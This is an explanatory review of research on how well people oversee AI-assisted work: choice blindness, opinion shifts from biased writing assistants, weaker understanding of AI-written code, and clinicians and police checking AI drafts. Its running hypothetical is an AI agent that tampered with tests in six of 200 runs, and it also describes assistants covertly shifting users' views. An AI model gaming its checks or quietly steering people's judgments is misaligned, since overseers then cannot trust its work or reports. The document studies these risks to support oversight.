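The result has held up in many settings, but the share of changes that people notice varies widely. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) report in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* that Swedish voters noticed no more than 22% of altered answers in an election survey. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that US participants corrected 12% of altered political answers in an experiment that used a trick with a paper survey, and 41% in one that used a computer. One suggested reason for the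 gap is that people don't expect ink on paper to change but have seen computers malfunction. The two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the number of alterations. If this explanation is right, an evaluator who knows that assistants sometimes alter meaning should be more suspicious of an odd sentence than the paper-survey participants were of an altered answer.

The number of people who report noticing also depends on how researchers ask. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about one in ten adolescents spoke up at the moment of the swap, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. Some of them were probably too polite or unsure to object at the time. Others may have said they noticed when they hadn't, because being asked whether anything seemed odd encourages people to say yes.

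*Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues, partly from measurements of pupil size, that many participants detect the swap without reporting it. The Argentine study *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) similarly found that people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the change. An evaluator might likewise feel uneasy about an altered conclusion without knowing why, but this would help the colleague only if the evaluator mentioned it.

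Forgetting doesn't fully explain choice blindness. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people rated how sympathetic some faces looked and then had to explain ratings that the experimenters had altered. According to the results section, they noticed 107 of 264 alterations, although the abstract gives roughly that share as missed. When participants later tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of cases. People can therefore remember their real judgment and still go along with a false one, perhaps because they see no reason to compare the two. Remembering a verdict well may not help an evaluator notice that a draft has changed it if they never check the draft against their memory.

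Warnings have had limited success in helping people notice that their judgment has been changed. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* tested them on eyewitnesses whose choice of suspect the experimenters had swapped for a different one. Warned witnesses noticed the swap sooner than unwarned witnesses, but they were no more likely to notice it at all.

In the experiment closest to an overseer's work, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose the better chatbot response in each pair, as people do to produce training data for language models. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the rejected response, labeled as the worker's choice, and asked for a justification. Workers detected 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One worker had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown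 the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

Many of the pairs were probably close calls, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The workers also spent little time on each pair and could no longer see the alternative. An evaluator who has spent a week on 200 runs knows the material far better, but one who approves dozens of short AI-written assessments in an afternoon works much as the workers did.

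### One's own argument under another name

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people judge an argument differently when they think someone else wrote it. In the study, 237 online participants solved five short logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and another participant's answer and argument, and could change their answer. On one problem, the reminder gave an answer the participant had not chosen, and the argument attributed to someone else was the participant's own.

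When the researchers described the trick at the end, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. Their rejections were usually right. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for correct ones, and the share with the correct answer rose from 41% to 62%.

In a second experiment, 174 participants gave a quick answer first and wrote their argument when they saw the problem again, to test whether people simply do better on a second viewing. Writing the argument changed few minds, and people were about as likely to abandon a correct answer as a wrong one. When their argument was then presented as someone else's, 58% of those who didn't notice it was their own rejected it, again mostly when it was wrong. Trouche and colleagues call this pattern selective laziness, because people are undemanding about the arguments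 they produce and careful with arguments they disagree with.

These figures leave out the roughly half of participants who said they had noticed, and those people had more often been right in the first place. The experiments also changed two things at once, because participants believed both that the argument was someone else's and that they themselves had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues think people are careful because they disagree with the conclusion, and earlier research found that people are also less critical of others' arguments when they agree with the conclusion.

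This gives some support to the idea that weak ownership makes a reviewer stricter. An evaluator has two reasons to examine the claim about ambiguous instructions if they see it as the assistant's and had suspected something else. If the claim matches what they already thought, knowing that the assistant wrote it may do little to make them examine it.

An evaluator who mistakes a claim for their own is likely to judge it more leniently. Zindulka and colleagues found that people often make this mistake with AI ideas they have put into their own words. The same evaluator could therefore judge a draft more leniently three weeks after rewriting it than on the day it arrived. Nobody appears to have tested this sequence with AI drafts.

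### Assistants that lean to one side

The assistant can also influence a judgment while the evaluator is still forming it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. The suggestions appeared when a writer paused, and the writer could accept them word by word.

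In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted slightly in both directions (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), and the posts shifted more (d of about 0.5). Convenience explains part of the shift in the posts, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more closely, but those who took four to six minutes still wrote posts that leaned towards its view. The report that the colleague has to rely on might likewise lean further towards an assistant's view than the evaluator does.

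Few participants noticed that their judgment had been changed. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed said it had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant could already have influenced the answers. Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed this in a follow-up published in Science Advances, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In their first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with suggestions that favoured the tests. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point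 scale than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the rest did not change their views. Most people with the biased assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that telling people about the bias before they wrote, or straight after, did not help. The experiments measured the shift only soon after people wrote,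 so it may fade.

It is still unclear why writing with a biased assistant changes people's opinions. They may adjust their views to match what they wrote, infer their views from it, or simply have the assistant's arguments fresher in mind. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 participants and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging suggestions before they had finished thinking of their own ideas, and then developed what the assistant had offered. Topics the assistant raised tended to appear in the finished essay, even outside the text writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result. An evaluator who asks for a draft before deciding what the six runs have in common can likewise reject the assistant's explanation, but is less likely to think of another.

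### Changes that writers approve

Researchers had built a bias into all of those assistants, but ordinary assistants also alter what people seem to think. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph. When asked to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, writers changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said this was because it expressed their opinion better.

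Readers who did not know which version was which rated writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, from the AI text than from the writers' own paragraphs. The increase in confidence was about 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs had sounded very unsure, and under three points for those who had already sounded sure. Giving the AI a full paragraph to rewrite, rather than only a rating, roughly halved the average distortion.

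Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme. Yet in another study with 669 writers, a pop-up warning that AI tends to have this effect did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. These results do not show that the writers failed to notice the stronger wording, since they may have noticed it and accepted it in exchange for a clearer paragraph.

Drafting with AI could change an evaluator's "the logs suggest" to "the logs show". If the pattern carries over to evaluation work, the most tentative findings would gain the most false certainty, and the evaluator would approve the new wording because it seemed to express what they meant better than their own.

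AI edits can also weaken a conclusion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic edited people's essays about self-driving cars. The edits often changed the writer's intended conclusion, for example by deleting a claim and leaving the essay more neutral or more positive about the technology. If an assistant softened an overseer's finding of tampering in this way, it would accidentally alter their written judgment, as Hall and colleagues did deliberately with a slip of paper.

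### Expertise, firm views and rubrics

Unlike nearly all of these participants, an evaluator has studied the evidence, and often has a firm view and a written rubric (a list of criteria for the verdict). Each of these differences probably helps, though none of the experiments tested professional overseers or gave people a rubric.

In the moral survey, people noticed reversals more often when they had strongly agreed or disagreed with the statement, but they still missed 31% of reversals of the most extreme ratings. Reversing a stronger rating changes it more (1 becomes 9, while 4 becomes only 6), so it is hard to tell whether people noticed because of the strength of their opinion or the size of the change. An evaluator would probably notice if "safe to release" became "unsafe to release", but might easily miss "only" becoming "mainly".

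Participants who saw themselves as having strong moral convictions were neither more nor less likely to notice the reversals. Being politically active did seem to help with current issues, since activists who rated these noticed more reversals than activists who rated general principles. Familiarity with the particular question may therefore protect people better than general self-assurance. The logic problems suggest something similar, because 64% of participants who had solved the altered problem correctly said they noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. An evaluator who worked out a finding from the logs is more like the first group, while one who accepted the assistant's explanation because it sounded plausible may be more like the second.

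People in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions and were more likely to notice its bias, though more than half of them still called it balanced. So a firm view offers some protection against a biased assistant. But even an expert may have no firm view on a new question, such as why this agent tampered in these six runs. An evaluator could then be almost as open to suggestion as a member of the public asked about social media, though the evaluator can use the logs to prove a suggestion wrong.

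A rubric helps most where it sets the verdict in advance. If the rubric fails any agent that tampers in more than 2% of runs, an agent that tampers in 6 of 200 runs (3%) fails however the assistant words the result. The evaluator can catch a draft that calls this a pass by checking the rubric. But few rubrics would cover whether ambiguous instructions caused the tampering, which is what the colleague is asking about. To check the draft's explanation, the evaluator has only the logs, any notes and their own memory.

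No study appears to have tested choice blindness with reports that an AI has edited. Wu swapped people's judgments of AI answers, but the participants had no report to defend and no time to get to know the material. Röttger and colleagues had people approve AI versions of their opinions, but measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers could identify the changes.

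## Finding errors in code written with AI

The most direct evidence on whether working with AI makes people miss errors later comes from programmers, because errors are easier to insert and count in a program than in a report. Evaluators write programs too. For example, the evaluator might have obtained the figure of 6 tampered runs in 200 from a short script, written with the assistant, that searches the logs for changes to the tests.

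In most of these experiments, people remembered or understood code less well when they had written it with AI. The one experiment that counted missed errors found a fairly small difference. Most participants were students, and none were recruited because they oversee AI for a living.

### Three small programs

Oertel and colleagues compared how people found errors in programs they had written themselves, programs they had written with AI and programs they had not seen before. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. The three Java tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, convert percentages into grades and calculate invoices. Different participants did different tasks with AI. The chatbot used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off to make it faster.

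The inserted errors were small changes, such as raising a number by one, reversing a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. All the altered programs still compiled, and participants had to find the errors by reading the code alone.

| | Written alone | Made with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
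| Modelled seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Found errors that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| False alarms, as a share of all marked errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The seconds per error come from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order of the tasks and the participant's skill. The raw averages are higher (37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds) because a few people were very slow. According to the model, participants took 28% longer per error in AI-assisted code than in self-written code, with a margin of error of 1% to 62%. The paper also reports that they took "268% longer" in self-written code than in unseen code, but this reverses the comparison and overstates the difference. Unseen code took about 2.7 times as long as self-written code, or 168% longer.

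Oertel and colleagues tested the time per error for statistical significance, but not the share of errors found. A rough test that treats all 280 errors in the two kinds of program as independent gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the gap between 88.5% and 80%. So the evidence that people miss more errors after working with AI, and don't just find them more slowly, is borderline.

Programming skill affected the time spent per error more than AI use did. Participants who rated their skill one point higher on a five-point scale took about 37% less time per error, while writing the code without AI reduced the time by about 22%.

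Oertel and colleagues measured how much of each AI-assisted program came from the chatbot's replies, and how much of the task description participants had copied into their prompts. Participants took longer to find each error when either share was higher, and those who copied a lot in both ways were slower than the two effects added together would predict. Participants who rated themselves more proficient with language models were also slower. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who copied a lot may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how interested they were in the task.

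In interviews, five participants said they later knew where to look for errors because of the mistakes they had made while programming. This may be one reason self-written code was easier to check. An evaluator who had to fix a faulty log search while writing a script will probably check that part first.

### What the saved time cost

On average, participants saved about ten minutes by writing a program with AI, and then spent half a minute longer checking it:

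time saved in writing = 24 min 41 s − 14 min 31 s = 10 min 10 s

extra time in checking = 2 min 33 s − 2 min 3 s = 30 s

net saving = 9 min 40 s

They also missed more errors. With four errors per program, the difference in the share found comes to about a third of an error:

extra errors missed = 4 × (0.885 − 0.80) = 0.34 per program

Dividing the net saving by 0.34 gives about 28 minutes saved for each additional error missed. By this estimate, using AI is worthwhile if a missed error takes less than 28 minutes to put right. It would not be worthwhile for an evaluator whose script undercounts tampering, because the colleague might release an unsafe agent based on the result.

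However, most finished programs probably contain far fewer than four errors. If only one program in ten contained a single error, and participants missed errors at the same rates, they would miss 0.0085 more errors per program when using AI. AI would then save about 19 hours for each extra missed error, which is worthwhile for most purposes. This assumes that AI-assisted programs start with no more errors than self-written ones, which the experiment did not test.

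Participants did not clearly use the time they saved to check more. Before submitting, 25 participants ran the supplied tests on the program they had written alone, and 27 ran them on the program they had made with AI. Seven reread the task description before submitting the program they had written alone, and 11 did so for the one made with AI. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them called it "a problem for my future self."

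Participants spent twice as long searching the unseen code as their own and still found the fewest errors in it, so more time might not have closed the gap. If an evaluator plans to check a script thoroughly only if someone asks about it, extra reading may not fully replace having worked on it.

### What inserted errors leave out

Every program had passed the tests before the search began, so the experiment provides little evidence about original errors. Participants must have dealt with some of these while writing their programs. When Oertel and colleagues tried the grade task with the chatbot themselves, its first answer was wrong all ten times, so people who did that task with AI probably had to repair a faulty draft. But when a submitted program failed a test, the experimenters helped by showing its author an example of the correct result next to the wrong one. An evaluator who wants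 to know why an agent tampered in six runs has no correct answer to compare with their own.

Participants also did not have to find omissions. Suppose the evaluator's script counts a run as tampered if the agent edits a test, but ignores runs in which the agent deletes one. Every line works as intended, so the evaluator has to think of deletion to notice the omission. Someone who writes the script alone might think of it while writing, or might overlook it both then and later. An assistant might also have suggested it. The experiment cannot show whether working alone or with an assistant better prevents such omissions.

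Participants looked for errors in the same session in which they wrote the code. The advantage of self-written code depended on memory, so it could shrink after three weeks, when they would remember fewer lines. It could also grow, if people can reconstruct their own reasoning from code more easily than an AI's.

### When an agent writes the code

A coding agent leaves its user less to do than a chatbot does, because it edits the program itself. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent or a restricted chatbot, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The two groups differed mainly in who wrote the code. The agent proposed changes to the students' files, which they could accept or reject. The chatbot could not see the files and offered only short, general examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

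The students had up to 50 minutes to build a browser game similar to noughts and crosses. Those with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then answered 12 questions about their own code and could see only the parts of it shown in the questions.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
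| What is this part of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students who used the agent could barely recognise their own code, doing little better than chance when asked which of two snippets was theirs. Many also didn't know what parts of their code were for. But they could predict the effect of a change as well as students who hadn't used the agent. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how a program behaves. If people do learn this, an evaluator could forget a script's code and still know how it would handle an unusual log.

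The agent's users also had more code to remember, since their main program file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot's users. This could explain some of the gap in recall. It less obviously explains the gap on questions about purpose, because those questions displayed the relevant code.

In a second task, the students had 20 minutes to extend their game, for instance by adding a reset button. Everyone now had to use the restricted chatbot, and only 16% said they had expected such a task. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to break down the difference in the share of requirements met, in percentage points:

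better starting program (+17.7) + weaker understanding (−20.4) + everything else (+6.5) = +3.8

The agent therefore seems to have helped students by giving them a better program to extend, and harmed them about as much by weakening their understanding of it. This breakdown is less reliable than the overall comparison because students were randomly assigned a tool, but not a level of understanding. The overall difference could itself be anywhere from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 24.

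Students who had done better on an initial test of web programming built better games when they used the chatbot. For students who used the agent, test scores did not clearly predict the quality of the game, but they still predicted how well the students understood the code. A laboratory therefore cannot tell from a working script whether the evaluator who submitted it could explain how it counts tampering.

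### Recall two days later

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* tested what 55 computer science students recalled immediately after programming and again 48 hours later. The students had up to 30 minutes for three introductory tasks, using either ChatGPT-4.5 or Google search without AI answers. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for the Google group. The recall test had ten open questions about general concepts and the details of the students' own solutions. Neither group's score fell much over the two days, from 41% to 39% for the ChatGPT group and from 53% to 52% for the Google group.

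Both groups forgot very little, with no reliable difference between them. This suggests that the ChatGPT group learned less at the start rather than forgetting faster. The trial that tested business students once, after 45 days, could not distinguish between these explanations. If evaluators are similar, most of the loss has already happened by the time they sign.

Two days is a short delay, though, and both groups answered the same questions twice. The first attempt may have helped everyone remember the answers, and so hidden some forgetting. The results were also less clear for the question that asked students to recall a line of their code. Among the 29 students who had used ChatGPT, the number who could not recall any line rose from seven to 12, while among the 26 others it stayed at one. But the number who recalled a line accurately fell only from 14 to 13 in the ChatGPT group, compared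 with 22 to 17 in the other group.

Students who used ChatGPT spent an average of 16.4 minutes on the tasks, and the others spent 24.1 minutes. The ChatGPT group's lower recall could therefore come from less time with the code, less thought per minute, or both. The researchers did not adjust for time, because saving time is one of ChatGPT's effects. The unadjusted comparison makes sense for someone who stops when the script works, but it is less relevant to an evaluator who uses the saved time to study the logs and might learn more from them than from writing a script.

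The averages also combine different ways of working. Fifteen of the students who had ChatGPT pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted its solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. One student asked it to act as a tutor and give hints. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second task.

On average, students who had used ChatGPT considered 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% for those who worked without AI. Two of the 29 ChatGPT users claimed sole authorship, compared with half of the other students. As with the ChatGPT essays, these answers may accurately describe who wrote the code. They do not show whether feeling less ownership made anyone remember less.

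### Asking for code or for an explanation

How people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested their knowledge of Trio, not of their own programs, so it measured whether they had acquired the skills to check such code.

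The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, or about 15 percentage points (d = 0.74). Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, and Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme that included the research, gives averages of 50% and 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think taught them more. The group with AI was not reliably faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts.

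Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
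| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the average programmer without AI. Those who had the AI do their debugging scored lowest, although they spent the most time. The highest scorers worked almost the same way as those who delegated everything, but they then asked about the code they had received. An evaluator could likewise ask the assistant how its script recognises tampering, and might discover that the script ignores deleted tests.

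The groups are tiny, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants chose their own way of working. Those who asked follow-up questions may be more curious or more skilled, and would have scored well with any tool. The same paper describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on later unaided tests by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains without it. However, these participants also chose how to use the assistant.

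The students whom Balepur and colleagues gave an agent showed a similar pattern. Those who copied requirements into their prompts answered 65% of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 74% for those who put the requirements into technical terms. Students who reviewed the agent's changes file by file scored 78%, and those who moved on without reviewing scored 62%. However, only seven students reviewed each file, and they had also done better on the initial skills test. Even they scored below the average for students who had written their own code with the chatbot. The chatbot was assigned at random, so the comparison with that group is better evidence than comparisons between habits the students chose themselves.

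### Studies that found little or no difference

*More Code, Less Understanding*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, found a modest drawback to using AI. The 69 participants, including 14 professional developers, each worked on one task with any AI tools they liked and one without. Each task, such as adding features to a simple Snake game, had a 75-minute limit. The typical participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without.

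Afterwards, participants answered questions about the code they had written, such as where it performed a step or why they had chosen an approach. They could look at the code but could not use AI or search the web. The median score was 87.5% for code written with AI and 100% for code written without it. Participants answered about eight questions per task, so the gap is roughly one wrong answer. They also had more finished work to explain when they had used AI.

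This test is closer to the colleague's visit than a memory quiz is, because the evaluator can open the report and the script while answering. But the participants had finished coding only minutes earlier. The researchers also excluded 21 of the original 90 participants, eight of them because they had written too little code to ask about, so the results may not apply to the weakest programmers.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) found no significant loss of understanding when students programmed with AI. Fifteen graduate students added features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot roughly halved the time they needed for the first part of the task, and they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without. Their understanding of the application averaged 7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and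 7.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An experiment with so few people would probably detect only a large difference. Everyone also used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which may have offset some loss of understanding. The questions covered the existing application, not the code participants had added. The experiment therefore does not show that Copilot is harmless. It does show that performance and understanding can differ widely, since one participant passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 out of 15 for understanding.

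Qiao and colleagues also compared the eight participants who understood the application best after using Copilot with the other seven. The eight switched from writing code to looking at code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the other seven spent 24%. Repeated checking may have improved the eight participants' understanding, or they may have already understood the code and so known what to check.

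In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied 21 people and, like Oertel and colleagues, found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. But developers who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it. They struggled to answer questions about the code and to apply what they had learned to new tasks.

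### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | AI | Test | Result with AI and in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35, mixed | Qwen3-32B chatbot | Errors in own code | 80% and 88.5% |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | GPT-4.1 agent | Questions on own code, mostly hidden | 59–74% and 75–96% |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | 55 students | ChatGPT-4.5 | Immediate recall of tasks and own code | 41% and 53% |
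| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | GPT-4o assistant | Knowledge of a new library | about 50% and 65% |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69, mixed | Any tools | Questions on own code, visible | 87.5% and 100% (medians) |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | GitHub Copilot | Questions on an existing application | 48% and 52% |

The percentages come from different tests, so a wider gap in one row doesn't necessarily mean a bigger effect. Still, the two experiments that let people see all of their own code found gaps of only 8.5 and 12.5 points, while the widest gap, 37 points, came from asking students which of two snippets was theirs. So part of the loss seems to be memory of the code's wording, which an evaluator can recover by opening the file. But students who had used the agent were also 23 points worse at explaining the purpose of code they could see on the screen, so memory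 isn't the only loss.

Experience did not clearly protect people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Most participants were professional or freelance developers, and the group with AI scored lower at every level of programming experience. But all of them were new to the library. An evaluator who has written log searches for years might understand an AI's version at a glance, and would then lose much less by not having written it.

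All of the named models are old by current standards, and a better model could change the result in either direction. Oertel and colleagues point out that users of a better model would have fewer mistakes to repair, and so less reason to study the code, but might also get code closer to what they expected. The length of the task may matter more. No participant worked for more than 75 minutes on one program, and many wrote only a few dozen lines. An agent that works alone for hours can leave an evaluator with far more code than anyone in these experiments had to understand.

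### Whether people knew how little they understood

Programmers had some idea that they understood AI-assisted code less well. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, 33 of the participants rated their understanding of both programs from 1 to 5 before they knew they would have to look for errors. Twelve rated their self-written program higher, three rated the AI-assisted one higher, and 18 rated the two equally. The ratings were informative, since participants took about 20% less time per error for each extra point they gave. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with AI also reported learning less than those without it.

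The students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues could also judge their understanding to some extent. Their self-ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores on questions about their code. But this calculation combined both groups, so some of the match may reflect that students with the agent rated themselves lower and also scored lower. That could happen even if individual students didn't know how well they understood their own programs.

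People therefore seem better at judging how well they understand code than at remembering which ideas came from an AI, where their confidence was nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. This is probably because they can notice when they cannot explain a line of code, whereas a wrong memory of who had an idea feels much like a correct one.

People who knew about the problem did not always act on it. Six of the programmers interviewed by Oertel and colleagues said they spend extra time studying generated code, and seven said they ask for less code at a time. Others accept a weaker understanding when the task is simple or the result is easy to check. Balepur and colleagues describe a student who rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite believing this would be "detrimental in the long run". On average, students who had used the agent still wanted to use it again.

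An evaluator who tells the colleague "I'm not sure how this script decides what counts as tampering" is probably giving an accurate warning, but an assurance that they understand the script is less reliable. Of the 33 programmers who rated their understanding of the program they had made with AI, 27 gave themselves a 4 or 5 out of 5, yet participants missed an average of one in five errors in those programs.

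## Reports and reviews drafted with AI at work

Much of what an evaluator signs is prose, in which errors are harder to count than in a program. Doctors, police officers and reviewers of research papers also sign text that an AI system drafted or helped to improve. In studies, they often let serious errors through when they check a draft, and people who see an AI's suggested answer usually adopt it. But hardly any of these studies tested what people remembered afterwards, so they are mostly evidence of inattention during the check, not of forgetting. Few participants oversaw AI systems, although people who label data and rate AI answers do similar work.

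### Replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer messages from patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and the clinician decides what to do with it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One got the name of a medicine wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

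At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error and at most 45% left the draft unchanged, at least 20% edited the draft but kept the error. The evaluator who moved a paragraph and softened a sentence may have done the same, since an edit shows little more than that someone read the part they changed.

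The researchers chose which drafts would contain errors, but the physicians never saw correct versions, so to them the errors were part of the original drafts. They had to use the patient's message and their own medical knowledge to notice that the advice was wrong. The experiment therefore resembles the evaluator's situation when signing the report rather than when the colleague later asks about it.

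No group of physicians wrote replies without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the drafts led to more errors than usual. A physician writing alone would probably not have given that outdated vaccine advice, but might have overlooked the blood clot.

Of the 20 physicians, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention overwork, and the possibility that a plausible answer made other diagnoses harder to think of. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other, though they would call for different remedies. Slowing down might help a physician who skims to catch more errors, but it might not help one who fails to think of another diagnosis because the draft's answer is plausible.

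In ordinary practice, clinicians seem more selective. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other trials with real patients also used few drafts, and edited nearly all of those they used before sending them. Clinicians at work can ignore a poor draft and write their own reply, which may keep some errors out. But we can't infer much from low use about how carefully they read the drafts they do send, and the physicians in Biro's study often edited faulty drafts without correcting the errors.

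Careful checking can also work well. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical notes, reports that human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. In the ketoacidosis case, the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses and left out the urgent possibility, which only five of the 20 physicians pointed out. An evaluator would face the same difficulty if the assistant's draft left out a run that did not fit the pattern.

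### Police reports and the officer's memory

A police officer who checks a report has usually witnessed the events in it. The main worry about AI drafts in policing is that reading one could change what the officer remembers.

*Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) describes Draft One, a product of the police technology company Axon. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person report. The officer can edit the report before swearing that it is true.

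Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that this puts a valuable source of evidence at risk. An officer might sense that someone was frightened, while the camera might record a remark the officer missed. If the officer gives an account before seeing the recording, investigators have two separate pieces of evidence, but reading an AI summary of the recording first may shape the officer's account, so that the two no longer confirm each other.

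Fortune (2024) describes a case from Oklahoma City in which AI drafted a sergeant's report in eight seconds. The draft included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing. The sergeant called the report completely accurate. But a year later, the sergeant might sincerely testify to having heard the colour at the scene, when the memory actually came from reading the draft. This failure of source memory is a realistic risk because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out, officers who testify months or years later typically rely on their reports for the details.

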